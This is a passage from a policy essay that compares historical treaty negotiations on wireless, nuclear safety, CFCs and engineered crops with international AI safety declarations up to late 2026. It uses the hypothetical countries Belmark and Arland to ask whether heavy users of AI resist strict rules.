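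The disaster had a clearer effect on the other rules adopted in London. A nearby ship, the Californian, missed the Titanic's distress calls because its only wireless operator had gone to bed. The new rules required ships in the first of three classes to keep a permanent watch, with at least two qualified operators. On ships in the second class, someone had to listen for the first ten minutes of every hour. Ships also needed emergency power that could run the wireless for six hours if the engines failed.

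The London conference had no power to make ships carry wireless, so it asked governments to require it. The 1914 convention on safety of life at sea required wireless on most ocean-going merchant ships with 50 or more people aboard. The First World War kept the convention from taking effect as planned, though several countries adopted parts of it.

These measures suited the wireless companies. The Marconigraph expected the London resolutions to increase demand for instruments and operators. Earlier, in January 1909, the liner Republic had collided with another ship off Nantucket, and its operator used wireless to call for help. Rescuers transferred about 1,650 people from the two ships, and only six were reported lost. Within weeks, a US House committee approved a bill to require wireless on passenger ships. The companies also supported this bill because it would bring them customers and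 didn't regulate how they worked, according to Howeth. Congress passed a similar law in 1910, but it still didn't require companies to exchange messages.

The effect of the disasters is therefore hard to separate from that of lobbying. After both accidents, governments moved fastest on rules that the industry had little reason to oppose. An AI accident might similarly lead governments to agree quickly on more testing if developers or testing firms expected to profit from it, but leave costlier restrictions unresolved.

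### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments took only a few months to draft and sign two conventions, one on giving early warning of a nuclear accident and one on helping afterwards. Neither required countries to change their reactors. Governments didn't adopt a convention on reactor safety until June 1994.

Odette Jankowitsch, secretary to the group of experts that drafted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, described the talks in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 54* (1994). The group had about 100 members from 45 countries and split into two camps.

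The first camp was mainly European countries with few or no nuclear power stations. They wanted a framework treaty that covered radioactive waste and research reactors as well as power stations, with detailed standards that governments could add to over time. Some also wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, to have mandatory control over safety.

The second camp consisted of regulators, engineers and officials from countries with large nuclear programmes. They wanted a single document of broad principles that applied only to operating power stations. Each country would report on its own safety measures, and the others would review the reports. This camp argued that governments' own interest in avoiding accidents would work better than outside control.

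The second camp largely won. The convention requires countries to have an independent regulator, for example, but leaves most technical limits to national law. Countries must submit reports for review at least every three years, and if they disagree about what the convention means, they only have to consult each other.

This outcome fits the idea that heavy users resist strict rules, since countries with many reactors would have had to pay for any upgrades and admit the inspectors. But Jankowitsch doesn't name the members of each camp, so we can't check how closely the split followed the number of reactors. The second camp also had a reasonable argument that a milder treaty might attract more countries, including those in central and eastern Europe whose reactors most worried their neighbours. By 2015, every country with nuclear power stations except Iran had joined, according to *A Failed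 Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015).

The Convention on Nuclear Safety was a compromise that nobody could enforce. In 2010, Japan reported that it had implemented the convention. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster the next year, it became clear that Japan probably hadn't met the convention's standards for independent regulation and safe siting.

### How reactor states could block the treaty

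The convention could take effect only after 22 states had ratified it, including at least 17 with a reactor that had already started up. At the time, 32 states had nuclear power stations in operation. Any 16 of them could have blocked the treaty by refusing to join, even if every other state had ratified it, and any 22 could have brought it into force on their own.

Unlike the nuclear test ban's rule, this one gave no single state a veto, but the convention still had to be acceptable to about half of the countries with reactors. Countries without reactors could take part in the negotiations and win arguments, but they couldn't create a working treaty on their own. The rule was also sensible, since a reactor safety treaty would have achieved little without the countries that run reactors. The convention took effect in October 1996.

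An AI agreement could include a similar rule, but its drafters would have to decide which countries to count. They could easily establish whether a state has a working reactor, but no public dataset shows how much a country depends on AI assistants. Negotiators would probably count states with frontier developers or large data centres instead, because those states would have most of the duties. The blocking power that went to reactor states in 1994 would then go mainly to the United States and China, and Belmark would have no more of it than Arland.

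### Old reactors and the Swiss amendment

Soon after Fukushima, Switzerland and Russia proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States refused, seeing this as interference in their own affairs.

Switzerland tried again in December 2013 with an amendment to the convention. New power stations would have to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that would contaminate the surrounding land for a long time. Under the amendment's last sentence, "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out suitable improvements.

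Many countries found the rule for new plants acceptable in principle, but the dispute was over existing ones. The United States and other countries with older reactors argued that upgrading them to modern standards would be too expensive or impossible, so the reactors would have to close. Russia also opposed the amendment, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, although it had earlier supported compulsory reviews. This may be because a review costs much less than rebuilding part of a reactor.

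In April 2014, two-thirds of the countries voting agreed to hold a conference on the amendment. But the participants then decided to proceed by consensus, so opponents could block the amendment. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the conference's president, Rafael Grossi, warned against a two-tier system with different rules for different countries. In February 2015, the conference dropped the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration, which isn't legally binding.

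The declaration kept much of the Swiss aim for new power stations. For existing ones, it called for regular safety assessments and improvements that were "reasonably practicable or achievable". An operator could argue that a costly upgrade did not meet that standard.

If reliance on nuclear power had decided countries' positions, France and Switzerland should have been the amendment's strongest opponents. These are rounded figures for the end of 2014:

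| Country | Reactors | Share of electricity from nuclear power (%) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 58 | 77 | Its regulator supported the amendment |
| Switzerland | 5 | 38 | Proposed the amendment |
| United States | 99 | 20 | Opposed the amendment |
| Russia | 34 | 19 | Opposed the amendment |
| India | 21 | 4 | Rejected compulsory standards after Fukushima |
| China | 23 | 2 | Rejected compulsory standards after Fukushima |

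The number of reactors doesn't explain the split either, since France had more than Russia. A better explanation, from Hibbs, is that European governments had long made operators keep upgrading old reactors, while American regulators had relied more on cheaper measures. European operators could afford the upgrades because they faced little competition. Bloomberg cites industry estimates that French utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones. The European Union had also adopted tougher rules for its members in July 2014. The amendment would therefore have added less to France's costs than to America's, so France could be a "pusher" despite depending heavily on nuclear power.

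Other interests may have mattered. Switzerland had decided in 2011 not to replace its reactors when they closed, so it had less to lose from strict rules in the long run. Companies that sold reactors also lobbied their governments, because they feared the requirements might favour a competitor's design. With so few countries and several possible explanations, we can't say exactly how much each interest contributed.

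Switzerland's top nuclear safety official, Hans Wanner, thought the resistance was mainly political, but also said many countries had feared the cost of upgrading old plants. Fukushima had drawn attention to the problem and made the Vienna Declaration possible, but it hadn't made the upgrades cheaper.

The dispute suggests that countries will accept strict rules for future AI models more readily than a recall of models already in use. It also suggests that countries should start early on measures they may later have to adopt. If Belmark's hospitals already tested every new assistant and kept trained staff in reserve, Belmark would have to change little to comply with a treaty that required both. A country that relied just as heavily on assistants but had done neither might oppose the same treaty.

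### Reactors and AI assistants

Nuclear power differs from AI assistants in who controls the technology. A country's nuclear reactors are on its own soil, under its own regulator. The United States could reject the Swiss amendment without worrying that Switzerland would switch off its reactors. Most countries rent access to AI assistants, so a supplier state could threaten to cut them off. Some countries buy reactors, fuel and parts from abroad, but a reactor can usually run for a year or more on the fuel already loaded, while a closed AI model can stop working within hours.

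AI suppliers can also repair what they have sold more easily than reactor suppliers can. A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can often correct it once for every customer, without sending anyone to Belmark's hospitals, while owners of old reactors have to pay for upgrades one plant at a time. Open-weight models are more like reactors, because each organisation that runs a copy must install any correction itself, and some won't.

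Nuclear power isn't a general-purpose technology either. It is used mainly to generate electricity, which can also come from gas, coal, water, wind and sunlight. AI assistants have many uses, and a substitute that is good enough for Belmark's discharge letters may be too weak to protect its networks.

Japan shows how much a substitute can matter. In 2010, it got almost 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. After Fukushima, it shut down one reactor after another, and in 2014 it generated no nuclear electricity. It avoided long-term blackouts by saving electricity and burning more imported gas, coal and oil, at great expense.

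## Why did users of CFCs accept limits that exporters of engineered crops resisted?

Substitutes also help explain why governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Users could replace them gradually, and the largest producers expected to sell the replacements. Exporters of genetically engineered crops had no such prospect in 1999, when they blocked a safety treaty that threatened their sales. In both negotiations, how much a country used the technology was a poor predictor of its position.

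Manufacturers used CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans, and to clean electronics. The chemicals are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. This frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed this explanation in 1974.

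### The positions on CFCs

The figures below, for the two commonest types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, come from McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*:

| Party | Output in 1986 (thousand tonnes) | Use |
|---|---|---|
| European Community | 372 | 53 per cent in aerosols, 32 per cent in foam |
| United States | 238 | Few aerosols, because of a 1978 ban |
| Japan | 73 | Also used large amounts of a third type, CFC-113, to clean electronics |

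Companies that reported to an American industry association made 749,000 tonnes in all. That total leaves out the Soviet Union and China.

The Community exported about 30 per cent of its output and used the rest, about 0.8 kilograms per person. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so Americans probably used roughly what American factories made, about 1 kilogram per person. Excluding aerosols, Americans used more than twice as much per person as Europeans.

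The United States nevertheless wanted much deeper cuts. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), at the April 1987 talks the Americans proposed a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by step-by-step cuts until only uses with no substitute remained. The Community proposed a freeze and one automatic cut of 20 per cent, with later reviews to decide on anything further. It argued that a stricter treaty would be pointless if major producers refused to sign, but one of its members, West Germany, called for urgent and severe restrictions.

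The cost to users can't explain these positions either. McDonald points out that the Community could halve its CFC use fairly easily by giving up aerosols, for which cheap alternatives already existed. The United States had already made that cut, so its further cuts would have to come from refrigerators and foam. The interest-based model of "pushers" and "draggers" fits these positions better if the cost of a rule includes what producers would lose as well as what users would pay.

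### The aerosol ban and DuPont

Before the 1978 ban, aerosols accounted for over half of American use of CFC-11 and CFC-12. European governments rejected a similar ban, so their producers kept that market. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with too many factories, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices didn't rise for more than a decade.

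DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, made nearly a quarter of the world's supply. In September 1986, it announced that it would support international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had several reasons. CFCs were no longer very profitable, and its scientists had concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer. Without a treaty, it also expected strict American rules that wouldn't bind its European competitors. And it thought it could develop substitutes better than most of its rivals and sell them at higher profit margins.

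DuPont's support had limits. On the day governments adopted the treaty, a company spokeswoman said the required cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. DuPont wanted to stop the growth of CFCs, which would signal to customers that they should prepare for a change, but it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years.

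The American government was also divided. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, suggested that people could protect themselves from ultraviolet light with hats and dark glasses. But limits were expected to prevent many deaths at a low cost. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (2024), a folder of White House papers, includes draft testimony from May 1987 in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the cost of freezing CFC-11 and CFC-12 at about $200 million by 2000. The EPA expected a worldwide freeze to prevent 1.8 million early deaths among Americans alive then or born by 2075. An industry group estimated the cost of a freeze at $1 billion. Even the industry estimate comes to less than $600 per death prevented, although it leaves out costs after 2000.

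Scientists had also come to agree on the likely harm. In April 1987, UNEP brought researchers together in Würzburg, West Germany, after European and American delegates had left an earlier meeting with quite different predictions. Each research group ran its own computer model on the same nine scenarios, and the results were very similar. The 1985 announcement of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica had already alarmed the public. But researchers didn't firmly link the hole to CFCs until after the treaty was ready, so governments acted on models and a strong suspicion.

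### Which came first, the substitutes or the treaty?

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, and required cuts of 20 per cent by mid-1993 and 50 per cent by mid-1998. One common account is that these limits forced companies to invent substitutes. Another is that governments could agree to the limits only because companies already had substitutes.

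By the late 1970s, DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the work in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation had faded. In early 1987, a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists convened by the EPA concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a market for more expensive substitutes. The panel thought that if regulation made CFCs expensive enough, the substitutes could be on sale within six years.

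For many buyers, the higher price of CFC substitutes hardly mattered. CFC-12 cost about 70 cents a pound, and DuPont expected to charge $2 to $4 for its main replacement. If a refrigerator held half a pound, switching would add at most $1.65 to its cost. But makers of insulating foam used far more of the chemicals relative to the price of their product, and they told the panel they couldn't afford a large increase.

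Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies' technology decisions largely determined how fast governments could tighten the treaty after 1987, and disputes the idea that regulation simply forced companies to innovate. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they relied on industry to tell them what was feasible. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and resumed the work in 1986, before there was a treaty. It spent over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

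This spending rose and fell with the prospect of regulation, which suggests that companies responded to expected limits as well as existing ones. The two accounts also fit different stages. Known substitutes for aerosols made the first cuts easy, especially in Europe, while the treaty created a market for the chemicals that made a complete phase-out possible.

Some of the best substitutes surprised the chemical companies. Electronics manufacturers switched from CFC-113 to water-based cleaning, or changed their production so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont to develop a replacement. A forecast based only on DuPont's research would have overestimated the treaty's cost.

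### The two-thirds rule

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. This rule gave more weight to countries that used more of the chemicals, whereas the rule for the nuclear safety convention counted states with reactors.

Negotiators argued about the threshold until days before the signing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*, the United States proposed a version that would have let any country with at least 10 per cent of world production block the treaty. American officials wanted to ensure that their companies wouldn't face competitors free to ignore the limits. Canada, France and several others objected, and New Zealand's chief delegate compared the idea to allocating votes on whaling by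 the size of each country's catch.

Under the two-thirds rule, countries that together accounted for more than a third of consumption could block the treaty. The United States and the Community each used about a third of what the reporting companies made, but somewhat less than a third of the true world total. They could easily block the treaty together, but neither could count on blocking it alone. The treaty took effect in January 1989.

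Countries that stayed outside the treaty also faced trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. They also planned to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to consider banning imports of products made with them, such as televisions. A country that refused to join could therefore lose export sales as well as its supply of CFCs.

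### How light users got more time and money

India and China used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators. Neither attended the first round of talks in December 1986, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients*, an American delegation report. Other developing countries argued for special treatment. Argentina said that industrialised countries were responsible for more than 80 per cent of the pollution and that limits shouldn't hold back development.

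The treaty let developing countries delay each limit by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. This was generous enough that India, with about 800 million people, and China, with about 1.1 billion, could together have used up to 570,000 tonnes a year. Halving the reporting companies' 1986 output of the two main CFCs would have cut it by only about 375,000 tonnes.

India and China still didn't join. They could make CFCs themselves, and they wanted help paying for the alternatives. Their bargaining power came mostly from their future use, which could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. By 1989, the United States and the Community both supported a complete phase-out by 2000, which made the potential growth in Indian and Chinese use even more important.

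Governments agreed to the phase-out in London in June 1990 and created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but they didn't get everything they wanted. Maxwell and Briscoe note that industrialised countries promised to help with access to technology but refused to make companies license it, which protected DuPont and its rivals.

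### The dispute over engineered crops

Engineered crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered directly, for example to let them survive a weedkiller. In 1996, governments began negotiating a treaty to protect wild plants and animals from any harm these organisms might cause when they crossed borders. By then, farmers in a few countries were adopting the crops quickly. The International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-biotech Applications, a body that promotes the technology, estimated that they covered 39.9 million hectares in 1999:

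| Country | Share of world area in 1999 (%) | Negotiating group |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | Miami Group |
| Argentina | 17 | Miami Group |
| Canada | 10 | Miami Group |
| China | 1 | Like-Minded Group |
| Australia | Under 1 | Miami Group |
| South Africa | Under 1 | Like-Minded Group |
| Chile and Uruguay | Too little to be listed | Miami Group |

The Miami Group formed in 1998 to defend agricultural exporters. The Like-Minded Group included most developing countries. The European Union, the countries of central and eastern Europe, and a Compromise Group that included Japan, Mexico and Switzerland each negotiated as a separate bloc.

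The hardest question was how to treat grain. Many countries wanted exporters to get an importing government's consent before sending any engineered organism. The Miami Group accepted this for seeds and other organisms meant for release into the environment, but not for grain meant for food or animal feed. Pomerance (2000), in *The Biosafety Protocol*, explains that the main proposal could have required a permit for each shipment. Pomerance ran American policy on the talks until 1999, so this is one side's account. In his view, ten years of experience had given no reason to think engineered crops were a significant threat to the environment.

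The European Union also wanted shippers to identify engineered grain. Shippers routinely mixed grain from many farms, so they would have had to test it or keep the engineered grain separate. The two sides disagreed about whether a country could refuse imports without scientific proof of harm, and whether the new treaty could override world trade rules.

Governments had planned to finish the treaty in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Session of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group on Biosafety* (1999) reports that the European Union offered a package in the final hours. Under it, the treaty's members would have decided at their first meeting how the consent rules should apply to grain. All the main groups except the Miami Group supported the package. Because the talks worked by consensus, six countries could block a deal that more than 130 others would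 have accepted. According to Pomerance, the United States preferred no agreement to a bad one.

### The compromise and who stayed out

Negotiators adopted the Cartagena Protocol in Montreal in January 2000. Exporters need an importing country's consent before they first send it a type of engineered seed or other engineered organism meant for release. The treaty doesn't require consent for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing, but the shipping documents must state that the grain "may contain" engineered organisms. Members would decide on more detailed labels later. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000) reports that negotiators settled this wording only during the closing session.

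Importing countries also won the right to restrict imports even if scientists are uncertain about the harm. The treaty's relationship to trade rules is ambiguous, because the text leaves existing rights unchanged but also states that the treaty is not subordinate to other agreements.

Any 50 countries could bring the Cartagena Protocol into force by ratifying it, however little they grew or traded. It took effect in September 2003 without the main exporters. Falkner and Gupta (2004) found in *Implementing the Biosafety Protocol* that more than 100 countries had ratified it by late 2004. Uruguay joined in 2011, but the other five members of the Miami Group have stayed out.

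The exporters therefore had a lot of power during drafting but none over whether the treaty took effect. This made it easier for importers to create a treaty, but harder to bind the countries that grew most of the crops. Members then had to choose between stricter rules and rules that might persuade exporters to join.

### How well does adoption explain the split?

An interest in selling farm products abroad explains countries' positions on strict rules better than their use of engineered crops does. Heavy use does seem to go with resistance in one respect, since the three countries with 99 per cent of the planted area were all in the Miami Group. But China grew more engineered crops than Australia, and they were on opposite sides. Chile and Uruguay grew almost none, yet they sided with the United States.

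Trade alone doesn't explain the resistance. Brazil was a huge agricultural exporter, but in Cartagena it wanted the treaty to cover all engineered organisms. Legal challenges had delayed commercial planting in Brazil, so strict rules would have been less of a burden, and some European customers preferred unmodified soybeans. By the first meeting of the treaty's members in 2004, farmers had planted engineered soybeans widely in southern Brazil, and the government had begun to allow their sale. At that meeting, Brazil opposed stricter requirements for grain. Adoption may have changed Brazil's position by making engineered soybeans part of its exports.

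Mexico also opposed stricter requirements in 2004, though it grew few engineered crops. Falkner and Gupta point out that its main trading partners, the United States and Canada, were outside the treaty. A country can therefore resist a rule because of what its suppliers do, as Italy did when it refused to exchange wireless messages openly because of its contract with Marconi.

### Why the outcomes differed

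Five conditions favoured agreement on CFCs but were weaker or missing for engineered crops:

| Condition | CFCs | Engineered crops |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Cheap for aerosols, more expensive for cooling | Ordinary crops, but separating the grain was costly |
| Agreement on harm | Rival models gave similar forecasts | Exporters doubted there was significant harm |
| Gains from selling the alternative | Large for the leading CFC producers | Few for countries already growing engineered crops |
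| Payments | Covered light users' extra costs | Helped poorer countries build up regulation, but did nothing for exporters |
| Cost of staying out | Loss of trade with members | Trade could continue |

Good substitutes weren't enough to make exporters accept limits. Ordinary soybeans had fed people and animals for centuries, so in one sense engineered soybeans were easier to replace than CFCs. But American farmers had no reason to give up engineered soybeans if they saw no danger in them, and no company like DuPont stood to profit from the change.

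Funding helped persuade India and China to accept limits on CFCs partly because they objected mainly to the cost of switching. A similar fund probably wouldn't have won over the Miami Group. Its largest member, the United States, was the world's richest country and objected on principle to restricting grain without evidence of harm.

With only two cases, we can't tell which of these conditions mattered most. The Montreal Protocol also limited domestic use of CFCs, while the Cartagena Protocol regulated trade and left American farmers free to plant whatever American law allowed. The United States might have resisted limits on planting even more strongly.

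### What carries over to AI assistants

Neither CFCs nor engineered crops are a general-purpose technology. CFCs came closer, since the EPA's consultants identified 81 applications and more than 600 ways to reduce use or emissions. But CFCs were used for a small number of physical jobs, and officials could list almost all of them. Nobody could make a reliable list for AI assistants, because staff at one of Belmark's hospitals could find a new use in an afternoon. If a treaty on AI assistants could not take effect until every use had a good substitute, it would never take effect.

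An AI agreement could still phase in its rules according to how easily users can switch. Governments retiring a risky model could end its use for writing discharge letters almost immediately, but give network security teams longer to find a replacement. They could also start with modest limits and review them as substitutes improved, as they did with CFCs. This gradual approach would work badly if any access to the model were dangerous.

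Developers might support such a rule if they expected to sell the safer replacement, but Belmark should consider carefully whose interests the rule would serve. Large chemical companies gained from the Montreal Protocol, while small producers, especially in developing countries, often couldn't make the new chemicals. Expensive safety tests could similarly leave Belmark with fewer suppliers and higher prices.

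Arland would find India's bargaining position harder to copy. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage wherever it is released, so growth in India's CFC use could undo cuts in Europe. If Arland's schools start using an assistant that has passed its safety tests, they add very little to the risk of an engineered pandemic. Since Arland also has no large data centres, other countries would have little reason to pay it to join.

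The Würzburg meeting may be a better precedent. Several countries' AI institutes could run the same tests on the same systems and compare results before negotiators argued about limits. This could settle disputes about what the systems can do, though governments might still disagree about how much risk to accept, as they did over engineered crops.

If an AI treaty needed ratification by countries with a set share of global use to take effect, as the Montreal Protocol did, Belmark would have more weight than Arland, and developers could supply the usage figures. That requirement would also help heavy users block rules they feared. If the treaty instead counted every country equally, as the Cartagena Protocol did, 50 countries that are customers of AI companies could bring it into force without the United States or China.

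## Do positions in AI safety talks follow adoption?

Governments' positions on frontier AI safety don't follow adoption closely. The best evidence of these positions is the declarations that governments have signed or refused to sign. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it is about protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than testing or limiting frontier models. Countries that use AI assistants heavily but have no frontier developer have been somewhat readier than others to call for outside control of frontier models, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Who was in office and who had drafted the declaration often seem to have mattered more.

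### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. All 28 governments that attended, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the European Union, according to Computer Weekly. They affirmed the need to develop AI safely and promised to cooperate more, but the declaration required no specific action, so both Belmark and Arland could have signed without giving anything up.

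At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on criteria for judging the risks of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. China took part but didn't sign. A smaller group of leaders went beyond safety in the Seoul Declaration, also promising to "bridge AI and digital divides between and within countries", according to the text published by the UK government.

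When France held the third summit in February 2025, "action" had replaced "safety" in the title. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, writes that many attendees thought it was closer to a trade show than a forum on managing AI. About 60 countries signed the final statement, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

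The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was mainly about spreading AI's benefits. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed its declaration, whose commitments were voluntary.

The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, moved in the same direction. In 2023, it agreed on a code of conduct, known as the Hiroshima process, for companies developing the most advanced AI. In 2025, its leaders promised a plan to help small firms adopt AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that officials updated the Hiroshima reporting rules in May 2026, but the leaders didn't mention the process in the texts they adopted at Evian the next month. Apart from child safety, their discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

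Governments more likely changed the summits' themes because of the gains they expected than because heavier use had made them less interested in risk. Adoption did rise in every G7 country over these years, but the themes changed within about 15 months of Bletchley, when few public bodies could have reorganised their work around assistants.

### The United Nations, Washington and Beijing

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular, non-binding Global Dialogue open to every member state. Before the dialogue's first meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that governments use it to produce a roadmap. The roadmap would include a common framework, developed with the scientific panel's help, for testing frontier models. Such a framework would be very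 useful to Arland, which has no institute of its own to run the tests.

In February 2026, countries held a recorded vote, which is rare in AI diplomacy, on appointing the panel's 40 members. In total, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote set the US government apart from nearly all others, whatever their use of AI.

The American and Chinese governments have also talked directly. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. That channel wouldn't, on its own, warn Belmark's hospitals about a faulty model. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they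 had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America pointed out that this second agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks.

### The September call and the Paris Call

Two declarations from autumn 2026 contain greater demands on developers than the summit texts did. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president led the first. According to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it at its launch on 21 September. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents and explore creating an international institution that could set standards and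 help verify compliance.

The signers added that oversight shouldn't widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and that every region should have access to expertise and trusted testing. Countries that fear falling behind would find this easier to support than a demand for limits alone.

France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, with both governments and companies as signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both lists include the same nine companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and Hugging Face, a platform for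 sharing models. The Canadian list also includes a tenth, Sakana AI, from Japan. Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers are on neither list.

The signers promised a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, and agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to decline.

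Copies of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on the difficult issue of verification. In the Élysée's official French version, the signers call for immediate results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian copy leaves out verification, perhaps because Ottawa posted an earlier draft.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call was weak. That seems right, since the text contains no deadlines or penalties, and the signers agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for incident reporting would help.

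Developers promised to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including models still in training, which could matter a great deal to customers. If a developer shut down the model used for Belmark's discharge letters, the hospitals would lose their assistant. The Paris Call doesn't require developers to warn customers first or to keep an older model running.

### Who uses AI and who signed

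The table lists 14 countries' positions beside Microsoft's estimates of AI use. The estimates are for the second quarter of 2026, except those for Denmark and South Africa (first quarter of 2026) and for Norway, Canada, China and India (second half of 2025). The Paris Call column is based on the Dutch list.

| Country | Working-age people using AI (%) | Hosts a frontier developer | September call | Paris Call |
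|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73 | No | Signed | No |
| Singapore | 64 | No | Signed | No |
| Ireland | 50 | No | Signed | No |
| France | 50 | No | No | Signed |
| Norway | 46 | No | Signed | Signed |
| United Kingdom | 44 | No | No | Signed |
| South Korea | 41 | No | No | No |
| Canada | 35 | No | Signed | Signed |
| United States | 33 | Yes | No | No |
| Denmark | 31 | No | Signed | No |
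| Japan | 25 | No | No | Signed |
| South Africa | 23 | No | Signed | No |
| China | 16 | Yes | No | No |
| India | 16 | No | No | No |

(Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so Britain counts here as having no frontier developer.)

Excluding the United States and China, four of the six heaviest users signed the September call, compared with three of the six lightest. Three of the heaviest users and two of the lightest signed the Paris Call. If one more light user had signed each text, there would be no difference between the groups.

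These 14 countries aren't a random sample, so this section also compares the 38 OECD members, most of which are rich. Seven of them were among the ten economies with the highest use in Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025. Four of those seven (Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain) signed the September call, compared with nine of the other 31. If use were unrelated to signing, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six.

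A missing signature is also weak evidence that a country opposes a text. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* made this point in September about France, which launched its own declaration seven weeks later. South Korea signed neither text but has had a binding AI law since January 2026.

Neither declaration includes a pause on training or the withdrawal of a model already in use. Outside testing and incident reporting were among the least burdensome rules in the worked example with Belmark and Arland, so a heavy user could sign both declarations and still oppose anything stricter. The table can't show which countries would accept a rule that burdened their hospitals.

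### Other explanations

The clearest difference in the table is between countries with and without a frontier developer. The United States and China signed neither text, whereas ten of the other 12 countries signed at least one. The US and Chinese governments would have had to regulate their own companies and let outsiders examine valuable models.

But there are only two such countries, and they are also the two strongest military powers and often avoid international oversight in other fields. Both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, so hosting a developer hasn't stopped them from signing texts that impose few obligations.

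Alliance with Washington explains less than it might seem to about which countries signed the September call. Several countries close to the American government signed it even though that government had not. Norway joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for cooperation on technology and economic security, in May 2026. ArcticToday's *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative* lists 13 members besides the United States, and five of them signed the call: Australia, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Eleven NATO members also signed, as did Kazakhstan, which has a military alliance with Russia.

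Income is harder to separate from adoption, because rich countries tend to use AI more. Most signers of the September call are rich, but Kenya, Moldova and South Africa also signed, while France, Japan and Sweden did not. Only about a third of OECD members signed, so wealth alone can't explain who did.

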